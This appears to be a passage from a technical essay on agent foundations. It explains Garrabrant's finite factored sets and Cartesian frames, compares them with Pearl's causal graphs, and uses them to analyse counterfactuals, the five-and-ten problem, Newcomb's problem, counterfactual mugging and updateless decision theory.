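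For the other direction, suppose that *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z* in every factorizing distribution. Any choice of positive weights gives such a distribution, so the two sides of the equation agree for all positive weights and must be identical as polynomials. The polynomial of *z* therefore divides the product of the polynomials of *x* ∩ *z* and *y* ∩ *z*, for all answers *x* and *y*.

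Polynomials, like whole numbers, split into prime pieces in only one way. Suppose some factor were in the histories of both *X* and *Y* given *z*, and take the prime piece of *z*'s polynomial that involves this factor. That piece must divide the polynomial of *x* ∩ *z* for every *x*, or that of *y* ∩ *z* for every *y*. In the first case the answer to *X* doesn't depend on the factor once we know *z*, and in the second the answer to *Y* doesn't, so the factor can't be in both histories.

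For the first bit and *D*, the equation reduces to *b*₀ = *b*₁, which holds when the second coin is fair but isn't an identity. The polynomial for "the bits differ" can't be factored, which reflects that learning the bits differ makes them dependent.

Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, uses a different argument, which avoids polynomials. Take two factorizing distributions, *P* and *P*′, that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor. Their average also factorizes. If events *A* and *B* are independent under *P*, *P*′ and the average, a few lines of algebra give

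$$(P(A)-P'(A))\,(P(B)-P'(B))=0$$

So no change to a single factor can affect the probabilities of both events. Mayer also shows that if some change to a factor affects *A*, then every change to that factor has others arbitrarily close to it that affect *A*. If a factor mattered to both events, some change to it would therefore affect both, which the equation rules out. The same argument works when we condition on *Z*.

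Ramana Kumar had checked the theorems about frames by computer and was doing the same for these results when Garrabrant gave the talk *Finite Factored Sets*.

### What the theorem adds to Pearl's

Pearl's theory has a similar theorem about causal graphs, in which each variable is a node with arrows from its direct causes and there are no directed cycles. The counterpart of conditional orthogonality is d-separation. Two nodes are d-separated given a set of nodes *Z* unless we can walk from one to the other, along arrows in either direction, so that the nodes of *Z* on the walk are exactly those where two arrows meet head to head. By the theorem, two nodes are d-separated given *Z* if and only if they are independent given *Z* in every distribution that fits the graph.

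Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph with finitely many nodes and values into a factored set. For each variable, this set has one factor for every combination of values that the variable's direct causes could take. They also restate the theory in terms of random variables, calling conditional orthogonality "structural independence" and a factored set with a function to what one can observe a "factored space model".

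Suppose the weather influences whether someone takes an umbrella. The factors are the weather, what the person would do in rain, and what the person would do in sun. Their eight combinations lead to the four worlds of the umbrella example. The history of rain is the weather alone, while the history of the umbrella contains all three factors, so rain is strictly before the umbrella. In general, two sets of nodes are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent in the factored set, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it. Pearl's theorem is therefore a special case.

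The new theorem covers more because *X*, *Y* and *Z* can be any partitions, including functions of other variables, which causal graphs have trouble with. Suppose one variable is an exact copy of another, and a third is a noisy reading of the copy. Once you know either the original or the copy, the other adds nothing about the reading. A rule that d-separation always obeys would then make the reading independent of both, which is false. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar case to show that no graph captures exactly these independences. Histories avoid this problem, which is why the researchers hope to use factored sets for variables at several levels of abstraction.

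But no factored set can match all the independences of two fair coins, or of any uniform distribution over four elements. In a factored set, if *X* is orthogonal to *Y* and to *Z*, it is orthogonal to the two together, because the history of a pair is the union of their histories. This rule fails for the independences of two fair coins, because the first bit is independent of the second and also of *D*, but the second bit and *D* together determine the first. Garrabrant considers this limitation a major obstacle to one of the uses he has in mind.

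### Why infinity is hard

The proof that a history exists intersects every set of factors that settles a question. With infinitely many factors, this can fail. Garrabrant gives an example that amounts to an endless series of coin tosses, where each toss is a factor and the question is whether heads comes up only finitely often. We can ignore the first toss, or the first million, and the remaining tosses still settle the question. No toss belongs to every set that settles it, so the intersection of those sets is empty. But we can't answer the question without looking at any tosses, so no smallest set exists.

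The theorem itself also has a problem with infinitely many coin tosses. "Is every toss heads?" and "Is every toss tails?" both depend on all the tosses, so they should not be orthogonal. But if the tosses are independent, the two events can't both have positive probability, because the chance of heads on successive tosses would have to approach one for the first and zero for the second. At least one of them therefore has probability zero, which makes it independent of everything. So the two questions are independent in every factorizing distribution without being orthogonal.

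Garrabrant expected the theorem to hold for finitely many factors, even if each had infinitely many answers. According to *Countable Factored Spaces*, Daniel Filan then extended all the results, including the theorem, to countable sets, which can have only finitely many nontrivial factors. *Countable Factored Spaces* allows countably many factors but restricts the questions. For coin tosses, a yes-or-no question is allowed only if some fixed, finite number of tosses always determines its answer. This restriction excludes both troublesome examples and makes history well defined. However, the post proves only one half of the theorem, that orthogonality implies independence.

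Mayer proves both halves of the theorem for any number of factors, but must first fix a reference distribution. The theorem then covers only factorizing distributions that assign probability zero to the same events as the reference, and events with probability zero no longer count as information. This solves the problem with all heads and all tails, because at least one of the questions now has an empty history. The question of whether heads comes up finitely often also has an empty history, because that event has probability zero or one whenever the tosses are independent.

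Even a better definition would need the reference distribution, as Mayer shows with a counterexample that has only two factors. Each factor consists of two copies of the interval from 0 to 1, so their product consists of four unit squares. Over part of this space, every answer to a certain question *Z* leaves four points, one in each square, which form the corners of a rectangle. In a finite set, this would make the factors independent given *Z*. Here the factors are not independent given *Z*, because *Z* is slightly stretched in one square and the corner there gets less than a quarter of the probability.

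With Mayer's illustrative numbers and a uniform distribution, each factor falls in its first copy with probability 32/63 given *Z*. If the factors were independent, the probability that both do so would be about 0.258, but it is 16/63, or about 0.254. The history of the first factor given *Z* must therefore contain both factors. However, for each rectangle, the factors are independent given *Z* under the distribution that puts equal weight on its four corners and none elsewhere, so on that rectangle the history contains only the first factor. The uniform distribution gives any single rectangle probability zero, so one such exception would not matter, but the rectangles together fill this part of the space. A history that was right for all these distributions would contain only the first factor throughout this part, which is wrong for the uniform distribution.

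Within these limits, Mayer justifies the definition of history by listing four properties that any such notion should have and proving that history is the largest notion with all four. One of these properties is that disjoint histories correspond to independence in all the distributions considered.

### Frames as factored sets with two factors

A finite frame with at least two rows and two columns is almost the same as a factored set model with two factors. The elements of the factored set are the cells of the matrix, the factors are "Which row?" and "Which column?", and the function maps each cell to the world in it. The only difference Garrabrant sees is that the model doesn't record which factor is the agent. A frame and its dual therefore give the same model.

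In the two-row umbrella frame, the row determines whether there is an umbrella and the column determines whether it rains, so umbrella and rain are orthogonal. In the four-row frame, the column still determines whether it rains, but some rows make the agent's choice depend on the weather, so whether there is an umbrella depends on both the row and the column. Rain is therefore strictly before the umbrella, as we would expect if the agent looks outside first.

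Garrabrant thinks that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that frames mostly fail to. Counting the possible histories supports him. In general, *n* factors allow 2ⁿ histories, so two factors allow only four: neither factor, the row, the column, or both. Everything that depends on both the agent and the environment is therefore simultaneous. In the four-row frame, taking the umbrella and getting wet both have the full history, so taking the umbrella doesn't come strictly before getting wet. If we add a third factor that determines whether the umbrella leaks, and the worlds record whether it does, then getting wet depends on all three factors. Taking the umbrella still depends on only two, so it comes strictly before getting wet.

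Factored sets also relax the assumption that the agent picks its row freely, with nothing in the frame coming before that choice. Garrabrant lets any partition of a factored set represent an agent, with its parts as the agent's options. The partition's history can include many factors, so the agent's choice can depend on the same factors as other events in its world. This fits Emmy better than a free choice of rows does, because her decision is a fact about her world. But even a factored set of two bits has fifteen such partitions, and the definition doesn't specify which of them should count as agents.

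## Can they say what would happen if the agent acted differently?

A frame needs entries even for options the agent will never take. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple choice to show how hard it can be for an agent to work out these entries itself. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money.

### The five-and-ten problem

The usual way to value an action is to average the values of its possible results, weighting each by its probability given that the agent takes the action. That probability is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of taking the action. If the agent knows its own program and works out that it will take the five, taking the ten has probability zero, so the fraction for taking the ten is undefined.

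Reasoning by proof avoids the fraction but can fail in a worse way. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the world is a simple program that pays out whatever bill the agent takes, and the agent knows both that program and its own. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The failure comes from the sentence *P*, which has this form even though the ten is worth more: "If the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing."

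1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The world then pays five dollars, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true, and the agent can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
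5. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So *P* has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, so thinking longer doesn't help. The agent never takes the ten because it has proved that taking it would get it nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten.

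The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten if it doesn't. We could instead build an agent that accepts any proof about what its actions lead to, tries short proofs first and then picks the better action. This agent takes the ten, since there is a very short proof of what each bill pays. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

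Another repair is to ensure that the agent is never certain what it will do. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* estimate the consequences of an action by conditioning on it, and the paper defines a "grain of uncertainty" as a positive probability for every history and action. This prevents division by zero, but the answers can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it should expect to be insane and to do badly as a result, so it goes left even if the right path is better.

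The agent could also occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which such an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program. He may overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable, even though he would not hire an agent that steals routinely.

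### A frame for the two bills

As a Cartesian frame, the choice has two rows and one column:

$$\begin{array}{c|c} & \text{the world}\\ \hline \text{take the five} & 5\\ \text{take the ten} & 10\end{array}$$

This frame contains the right answer to both "what if" questions. Each row has an entry whether or not the agent picks that row, so even an action the agent won't take has a definite result. The agent can ensure that it gets ten dollars.

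But any function from pairs to worlds makes a frame, so the agent's spurious belief is also a frame. It has 5 in the first row and 0 in the second. If the agent takes the five, both frames correctly predict what happens. Morphisms don't help us choose between the frames. There is none in either direction, because 10 appears only in the first frame and 0 only in the second. We know the first frame is right because we can read the world's program and see what it would do with a different agent.

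Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about decision problems in general. We describe a problem, plug in an agent, and try another agent if the first does badly. To do this, we must already have divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent fits, "which is most of the work!" An agent inside the world can't observe how the rest of the world depends on it.

They consider the reply that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them. They don't think this removes the puzzle, since people reliably take the ten and must be doing something right. Someone asked what would happen if she took the five might answer that she would have to be blind. That prediction is odd but harmless, because it still makes the five look worse. The formal agent makes an equally odd prediction about the ten, the better option.

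So for counterfactuals about actions, frames supply a definition but give the agent no way to find the correct entries.

### Newcomb's problem in two frames

Everyone agrees on the correct frame for the two bills, but people disagree about the frame for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the opaque box holds a million dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise, while the second box always holds a thousand. There are four possible totals, and each corresponds to one combination of what the agent took and whether the opaque box was full, so we can use the totals as the worlds.

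With these payoffs, the frame that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is:

$$N_1=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{full} & \text{empty}\\ \hline \text{one box} & 1{,}000{,}000 & 0\\ \text{both boxes} & 1{,}001{,}000 & 1{,}000\end{array}$$

Taking both boxes is a thousand dollars better in each column, so it dominates. But suppose the modeler treats the predictor as infallible and lets its prediction follow from the agent's choice. This second frame is an illustration and does not come from their paper:

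$$N_2=\begin{array}{c|c} & \text{accurate predictor}\\ \hline \text{one box} & 1{,}000{,}000\\ \text{both boxes} & 1{,}000\end{array}$$

Taking one box now earns 999,000 dollars more than taking both. The agent has no influence over whether the opaque box is full in the first frame, but controls this completely in the second.

Each frame matches one side of a dispute over Newcomb's problem. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes even when they are transparent, because this guarantees a thousand dollars more. It grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most of those who take both leave with a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom it criticizes, judge a pattern of behavior by how well it serves the agent, and so favor taking one box. Choosing a frame largely settles the dispute, but the theory of frames doesn't determine which one to choose.

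We can also allow for a fallible predictor without returning to the first frame. Let the columns record whether the prediction is right or wrong:

$$N_3=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{right} & \text{wrong}\\ \hline \text{one box} & 1{,}000{,}000 & 0\\ \text{both boxes} & 1{,}000 & 1{,}001{,}000\end{array}$$

The first and third frames contain the same four worlds in the same two rows, but the entries in the second row are swapped. Neither option dominates in the third frame. If the predictor is equally reliable whichever option the agent takes, taking one box has the higher average payoff when the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time. Deleting the "wrong" column from the third frame, an operation Garrabrant and colleagues call assuming, produces the one-column frame. Deleting columns from the first frame cannot produce it.

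Cartesian frames provide an exact way to write down competing descriptions of a Newcomblike problem, but they don't provide a result that favors one of them.

### Changing one factor and keeping the rest

Factored sets have a built-in operation for asking "what if". Garrabrant's chimera function takes two elements *s* and *t* and a set *C* of factors, and returns the element that agrees with *s* on every factor in *C* and with *t* on all the others. We can read this as starting from what actually happened, *t*, and changing only the factors in *C* to their values in *s*. This always gives exactly one result, whereas a logical "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.

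The function behaves as we would expect of a change. Setting factors to the values they already have does nothing, and if we set the same factors twice, only the second setting matters. But the result depends on which factors we use. Suppose the actual string of two bits is 01 and we change the first bit to the value it has in 10. With the two bits as factors, the second bit stays as it was. If the factors are instead the first bit and *D*, the question of whether the bits differ, then the bits must go on differing:

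$$\{B_1,B_2\}:\ \chi_{\{B_1\}}(10,01)=11\qquad\qquad \{B_1,D\}:\ \chi_{\{B_1\}}(10,01)=10$$

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose the agent took both boxes and got a thousand dollars, and we ask what would have happened if it had taken only the opaque box. If the factors are the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box, the box stays empty and the agent gets nothing. If the factors are the agent's choice and whether the prediction is right, the prediction stays right and the agent gets a million dollars. These two factorizations are the first and third frames again, so the chimera function alone doesn't settle the dispute here either.

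### Questions that are too coarse

The chimera function changes factors, but people also ask about changes to things that aren't factors. Suppose a two-bit string is 00 and its bits are the factors. What would the string be if the bits differed? It could be 01 or 10, and the question doesn't determine which.

Garrabrant's term for a question without this problem is "counterfactable". A question *X* is counterfactable if it carries as much information as all the factors in its history together. Some questions fail this test but are precise enough for a particular purpose. If *W* is a description of everything we care about, *X* is counterfactable relative to *W* if, once we know the answer to *X*, the factors in its history have no further bearing on *W*. In symbols, where ⋁ stands for the common refinement of a set of partitions:

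$$X=\bigvee h(X)\qquad\qquad \bigvee h(X)\perp W\mid X$$

The question "Do the bits differ?" fails the first test because it has only two answers, while the two bits in its history together distinguish all four strings. If *W* is the first bit, the question also fails the second test, because 01 and 10 have different first bits. We can add a third factor, the power supply of a bell that rings if the bits differ and the power is on. If *W* is whether the bell rings, the question passes the second test, because 01 and 10 have the same effect on the bell. It would fail again if the bell's pitch depended on the first bit and *W* included the pitch.

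This explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. An unclear counterfactual lumps together several changes whose effects differ in ways we care about. Garrabrant compares it to an image with fewer pixels than the monitor, which usually has no single best way to fill the screen. Supposing one answer to a question can also be clear when supposing the other isn't. "What if both bits were 1?" leads to 11 from any starting point, but "what if they weren't both 1?" could lead to 00, 01 or 10.

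In 2022 Garrabrant used this idea to compare the two main theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what we should expect on learning that the agent took it. Causal decision theory rates it by what the action would bring about, holding fixed whatever the action doesn't affect. Garrabrant shows that we can describe both as ways to fill in missing detail. Each replaces the action with a more specific event that is counterfactable, then applies the chimera function.

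Suppose that rain has probability one half, and that a woman takes an umbrella 90% of the time in rain and 10% of the time in sun. The factors are again the weather, what she would do in rain and what she would do in sun. One sunny day she leaves the umbrella at home, and we ask what would have happened if she had taken it. The causal answer changes her to someone who takes it in any weather, and the day stays sunny. The evidential answer redraws all three factors conditional on her having an umbrella, so the day is rainy with probability 0.9.

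If the options are already counterfactable, the two theories agree. Garrabrant proves this for agents that choose a policy before observing anything, assuming every combination of factors has positive probability. In other cases, he considers both theories wrong about the missing detail. He thinks the right way to fill it in depends on how the agent actually reaches its decision, but he gives no rule for working this out.

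One reader doubted that the definition could apply to the real world. Signals travel so fast compared with the planet's size that the history of any real event includes almost everything that has happened on Earth. The reader found it confusing to imagine a snowstorm in Vermont last night while keeping the previous day's weather, which didn't lead to one. So a counterfactable event might have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some moment. Another reader replied that the world is highly modular and much less entangled than it could be.

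Garrabrant answered that the definition was for agents that are already too demanding to compute. Other agents could take some facts as given, which shrinks the histories. For example, two prisoners in separate cells could take as given everything that happened before their separation. These other agents could also use a coarse description of the world, or treat being counterfactable as a matter of degree. These replies make the idea more plausible, but he didn't work them out.

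A reader also commented on Garrabrant's proposal to apply the same test to the output of an opaque machine-learning system. The reader pointed out that a complete record of the system's computation would contain all the relevant information, but we still wouldn't know which part of it would reveal that the system was deceiving us. Garrabrant agreed, and said it is our understanding of the output that needs to pass the test. The same worry applies to choices, since it is easy to make an option counterfactable by specifying everything but hard to find the detail that matters.

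### Copies of the agent

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and less over agents that merely resemble it, but they ask how this would work.

A frame can give an agent no control over another agent's action, by making that action part of the environment, or full control, by having a single row fix both agents' actions. Factored sets can also represent cases in between. In Garrabrant's example, two players with similar psychologies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each decides whether to cooperate. We can model this with one factor for the reasoning they share and one for each player's own quirks. The history of each player's action then contains the shared factor and that player's own factor, so the actions are not orthogonal and neither comes before the other.

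The question "What if I cooperated?" is then too coarse, because the answer depends on why the player cooperates. If the shared reasoning had come out differently, the other player might cooperate too, whereas a personal quirk wouldn't affect the other player's choice. The model shows that we need to know how much of the players' reasoning is shared, but somebody still has to find that out.

Exact copies need no special treatment in a factored set. If two questions have the same answer in every element, they are the same partition, so it makes no sense to ask which one a third thing depends on. Garrabrant told Filan that he would treat Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor this way. The agent's action is a single variable that affects both how the predictor fills the box and what the agent takes. This seems circular only because the logical order differs from the order in physical time.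 But if the set includes elements where the prediction is wrong, the prediction and the action are different partitions, and we have to decide which factors each depends on.

For copies of the agent, the frameworks define different kinds of dependence, but they don't determine which kind holds between two actual agents.

### Untangling the loop

Decisions can seem circular even when there are no copies of the agent. In a game of Go, a player's choice of move depends on what she thinks will happen next, and what happens next depends on her move. Filan pointed out that if her expectation also depends on what actually happens next, these dependencies form a loop, which causal graphs can't contain.

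Garrabrant suggests that the loop comes from confusing the effects with the player's model of them. Suppose the model is a coarser version of the effects, one that leaves out details. In a factored set, a coarser question never comes later than a finer one, because any factors that settle the finer question also settle the coarser one. The model can therefore come before the decision, and the decision before the full effects.

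For example, suppose one factor determines who wins the game. The player's move depends on that factor and her mood, and the full course of the game depends on both of these and the opponent's mood. "Who wins?" is then strictly before the move, which is strictly before the full game. This ordering isn't circular, even though the winner is part of the outcome.

In the example, her mood can change her move but not the winner, so that part of her decision could not affect the result she predicted. This limitation arises whenever the model comes strictly before the decision, because some factor must then affect the decision but not the modeled effects. The proposal also covers only the effects of the move she makes. To choose between two moves, she needs a prediction for each, but a coarser version of what actually happens contains no prediction for the move she rejects.

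Filan's simpler objection was that people's predictions can be wrong, so they aren't just reality with the details removed. Garrabrant accepted this, but said that relationships that fail in full detail may still hold exactly in a high-level description. He finds the need for coarser versions clearest when an agent can partly simulate its own predictor. The agent can't contain a complete copy of its own computation, so it can hold only some abstract facts about what it will do. He describes all this as a source of hope, and in 2024 he and his colleagues still treated actions caused by a model of their consequences as a speculative application.

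### Actions the agent has ruled out

The agent with the two bills can also prove that it will take the five, so it needs a logical counterfactual, an account of what would follow from something it has shown to be impossible. Demski and Garrabrant note that this requirement rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

Neither framework yet provides a way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. If we include only logically possible worlds, the question of which bill the agent takes has a single answer. The frame then has one row, and the question can't be a factor, since a factor needs at least two answers. If we add an element in which the agent takes the ten, the chimera function will return it, but we must decide for ourselves whether the agent gets ten dollars there or nothing, which is what the spurious proof got wrong.

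## Can they say when an agent may act on what it sees?

Someone who sees rain usually decides what to do as if rain were the only possibility, without considering what she would have done in sunshine. Decision theorists call this updating on an observation. But the problem of counterfactuals also covers observations the agent could have made but didn't, because these should sometimes affect what it does.

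### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, a predictor that is always honest and right, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about the game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

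| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once you update on tails, paying only loses you $100. One reader objected to Nesov that the coin has already landed, so paying can't make the $10,000 any more likely. But before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays, and you might even have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory are inconsistent because they refuse when Omega asks, but would have seen the value of agreeing if consulted beforehand.

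The case for paying doesn't depend on a taste for gambling, because a symmetric version of the puzzle removes the gamble. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Someone who pays always gains $9,900, while someone who ignores the other result gains nothing.

The puzzle doesn't need a perfect predictor either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game. Alice receives a high or a low card, each with probability one half, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

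If Alice gets a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, which costs her a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. She does better by hiding a low card, because giving up 25 cents then saves her 75 cents when the card is high.

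### Choosing a policy first

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends paying Omega and hiding the card. An updateless agent keeps the possibilities that its observation rules out, and acts on the policy that looked best before it observed anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a later version of the theory as a formula. For each policy *f*, which assigns an action to every possible observation, the agent calculates

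$$EU(f)=\sum_{w}M(f,w)\,U(w)$$

Here *w* ranges over the ways things could go, *M*(*f*, *w*) is the probability of *w* if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*w*) is the value of *w*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and takes the action that policy prescribes for its actual observation. It doesn't use the observation to update any probabilities.

An agent that chooses a whole policy will still refuse to pay Omega if it calculates the value of each policy from what it now knows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this precise: to act as it would ideally have committed to act, an agent has to choose its decision rule instead of a single decision, and also stop conditioning on its observations.

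The recommendation depends heavily on what the agent expected at the start. Another of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either of them, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%.

The two approaches usually agree. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which favors choosing policies, grants that conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. An agent assigns probabilities to the color of each ball before it is drawn and is scored on their accuracy. After one red ball is drawn, the best policy assigns probability 4/9 to red, as ordinary updating does.

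Dai also explains informally that an agent can safely ignore a possible world if the agent never receives its current input there and the world doesn't depend logically on the agent's output. Garrabrant turns this remark into an exact definition in both of his frameworks.

### Two ways to split an agent

In a Cartesian frame, a fact is observable if the agent can choose any policy that depends on it. Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observability for questions with finitely many answers. One corresponds to updating and another to not updating.

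The additive definition uses a product of smaller frames, one for each answer. In the umbrella example, the part of the agent that decides what to do in rain can assume that it will rain. This is the updateful view, since that part treats the sunny worlds as if they didn't exist.

The multiplicative definition splits the agent into a team instead, again with one member for each answer. Each member keeps all the worlds, but has a guarantee that its choice makes no difference in worlds with a different answer. The member who decides for rain has this frame:

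$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun, umbrella} & \text{sun, none}\\ \hline \text{umbrella if rain} & UR & US & NS\\ \text{none if rain} & NR & US & NS\end{array}$$

The two sunny columns represent what the other member does in sun. To this member, the other one is part of the environment. Formally, an agent is powerless outside a set *S* if, for any two of its options *a*₀ and *a*₁ and any column *e*,

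$$a_0\cdot e\notin S\ \Rightarrow\ a_0\cdot e=a_1\cdot e$$

The tensor operation, ⊗, combines the members into a team that chooses an option for each member. The tensor of the two umbrella deciders is the original frame, with four rows and two columns.

**Theorem.** Let *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ partition a non-empty set of worlds, and let *C* be a frame with at least one row. Then *C* is equivalent to a product *C*₁ & … & *C*ₙ in which each *C*ᵢ contains only worlds in *S*ᵢ, if and only if it is equivalent to a tensor *D*₁ ⊗ … ⊗ *D*ₙ in which each *D*ᵢ's agent is powerless outside *S*ᵢ.

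A team of this kind observes the answer to a yes-or-no question because it can combine any two of its options into one that means "the first if *S* holds, the second if not". Suppose the first member is powerless outside *S* and the second is powerless inside it. For the options (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), the combined option is (*a*₁, *b*₂). If it leads into *S*, the second member's choice made no difference, so (*a*₁, *b*₁) would have led to the same world. If it leads outside *S*, the first member's choice made no difference, so (*a*₂, *b*₂) would have led to the same world.

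The other direction is harder to prove. A reader found a faulty step in the original argument and a counterexample in which the agent has no options. The reader later repaired the step and confirmed that the multiplicative definition works if it exempts such agents.

Garrabrant calls the multiplicative definition updateless and prefers it, although it is more complicated. The theorem shows that the two views are equivalent if the agent truly observes the fact, but he argues that they differ when observation is approximate. Suppose the agent relies on a rain gauge that occasionally reads dry when it is raining. This adds a column in which it rains but the agent does what it had planned for sun. Rain is then no longer observable under any of the eight definitions, because the agent has no option in which it takes the umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it whenever it's sunny.

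The part of the agent that acts on a dry reading can no longer assume it is sunny. If it does, it discards the rainy worlds and can't consider even a disaster in them. An updateless part keeps those worlds and can treat its effect there as small. This is reasonable, but frames don't measure the size of an effect, so Garrabrant offers it as a reason for his preference, not as a theorem. An updateful agent can also avoid the problem in this example if the worlds include the gauge's reading, because it can update on that reading, which it observes exactly.

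### Observation in a factored set

The paper on factored sets builds both requirements into one definition. Let *A* be a partition of a finite factored set *S* whose parts are the agent's options, let *E* be an event, such as rain, and let *W* be a partition that records everything the agent cares about. Then *A* observes *E* with respect to *W* if

$$A\perp\{E,\ S\setminus E\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\perp W\mid S\setminus E$$

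In words, the agent's choice has no factor in common with whether *E* holds, and if *E* doesn't hold, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Garrabrant points out that *E* doesn't have to be true. The definition means that the agent can safely assume *E* when it decides.

We can use the fundamental theorem to check that the assumption is safe. Take any distribution that factorizes over the set and gives *E* a probability strictly between zero and one. Let *V*(*a*) be the average value of what happens if the agent takes option *a*. The two conditions imply that

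$$V(a)=P(E)\,V(a\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,V(\text{not }E)$$

The probabilities on the right don't depend on *a*, because the choice is independent of *E*. The last term doesn't depend on *a* either, because the choice makes no difference when *E* fails. The best option given *E* is therefore also the best option overall.

Ordinary weather passes this test. As before, let the factors be the weather, a woman's plan for rain, and her plan for sun, and let *W* record the weather and whether she has an umbrella. Let *A* be her plan for rain. *A* shares no factor with the weather, and given sun, *W* depends only on her plan for sun. Her plan for rain therefore observes rain, and she can make it without thinking about sunny days.

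Her plan as a whole doesn't observe rain, since part of it matters in sun. Garrabrant has another definition for this case, similar to the team of umbrella deciders. An agent observes a question if its choice is orthogonal to the question and splits into parts, one for each answer, with each part mattering only if its answer is true. The woman's plan splits into a part for rain and a part for sun, so she observes the weather.

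Dai's urn also passes. The agent's prediction after a particular series of draws can't affect the draws, and doesn't affect the score if the balls come out differently, so the best policy there agrees with ordinary updating.

What counts as observed also depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose the woman must decide whether to take the umbrella without knowing the weather, so she has only two options. If she cares about carrying an umbrella in sun, she doesn't observe rain. But if she cares only about staying dry, her choice makes no difference in sun, and the definition counts her as observing rain even though she never looked outside. She can simply assume rain and take the umbrella. In this sense, "observes" describes which possibilities an agent can safely ignore, and the agent doesn't need to receive any information.

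### Where the conditions fail

In transparent Newcomb, which Garrabrant takes from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds a thousand dollars. The other holds a million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box when it saw the million inside. Otherwise it is empty. An agent that sees the million and updates on it will take both boxes to get the extra thousand.

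But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever it sees an empty one. If it would take only the full box on seeing the million, it gets $990,010 on average. If it would take both, it gets $11,000 on average, mostly because it rarely sees the million.

Let *A* be what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and let *E* be the event that the box is full. Whether the box is full depends on *A* and on whether the predictor makes a mistake, so *A* and *E* share a factor. The agent therefore doesn't observe that the box is full, even though the money is in plain view. If the agent cares only about money, the other condition holds, because its plan for a full box doesn't affect what it gets when the box is empty.

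The same condition fails in a blackmail case from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their agent Fiona receives a message threatening that she will lose a million dollars unless she pays. The blackmailer sends such messages only to people he expects to pay. Fiona refuses, and for the same reason takes one box in transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she may seem to be ignoring information, but they answer that when she imagines refusing, she should imagine a world in which she was never blackmailed.

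The definition doesn't show that Fiona is right. Someone who would take both transparent boxes, as *On Functional Decision Theory* recommends, can agree that the agent's choice and the box's contents share a factor, but deny that this matters once the agent sees the money.

Garrabrant describes this condition as requiring that the choice can't affect whether *E* holds. The formal version is stricter, because a common cause also violates it. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to leave their umbrellas at home, and a test shows that a woman has the gene. Leaving her umbrella at home can't give her the gene, but the gene is in the history of her choice, so under the formal condition she doesn't observe that she has it. A causal decision theorist would see nothing wrong with her assuming that she has it.

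In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice doesn't influence the coin, so that condition holds. But given heads, whether the agent gets $10,000 depends only on whether it would have paid on tails. The choice therefore matters in the heads worlds, which the agent would like to ignore, so the agent doesn't observe tails. If Omega tossed a second coin to decide whether to give the $10,000, instead of predicting the agent's choice, the agent would observe tails and could safely refuse to pay.

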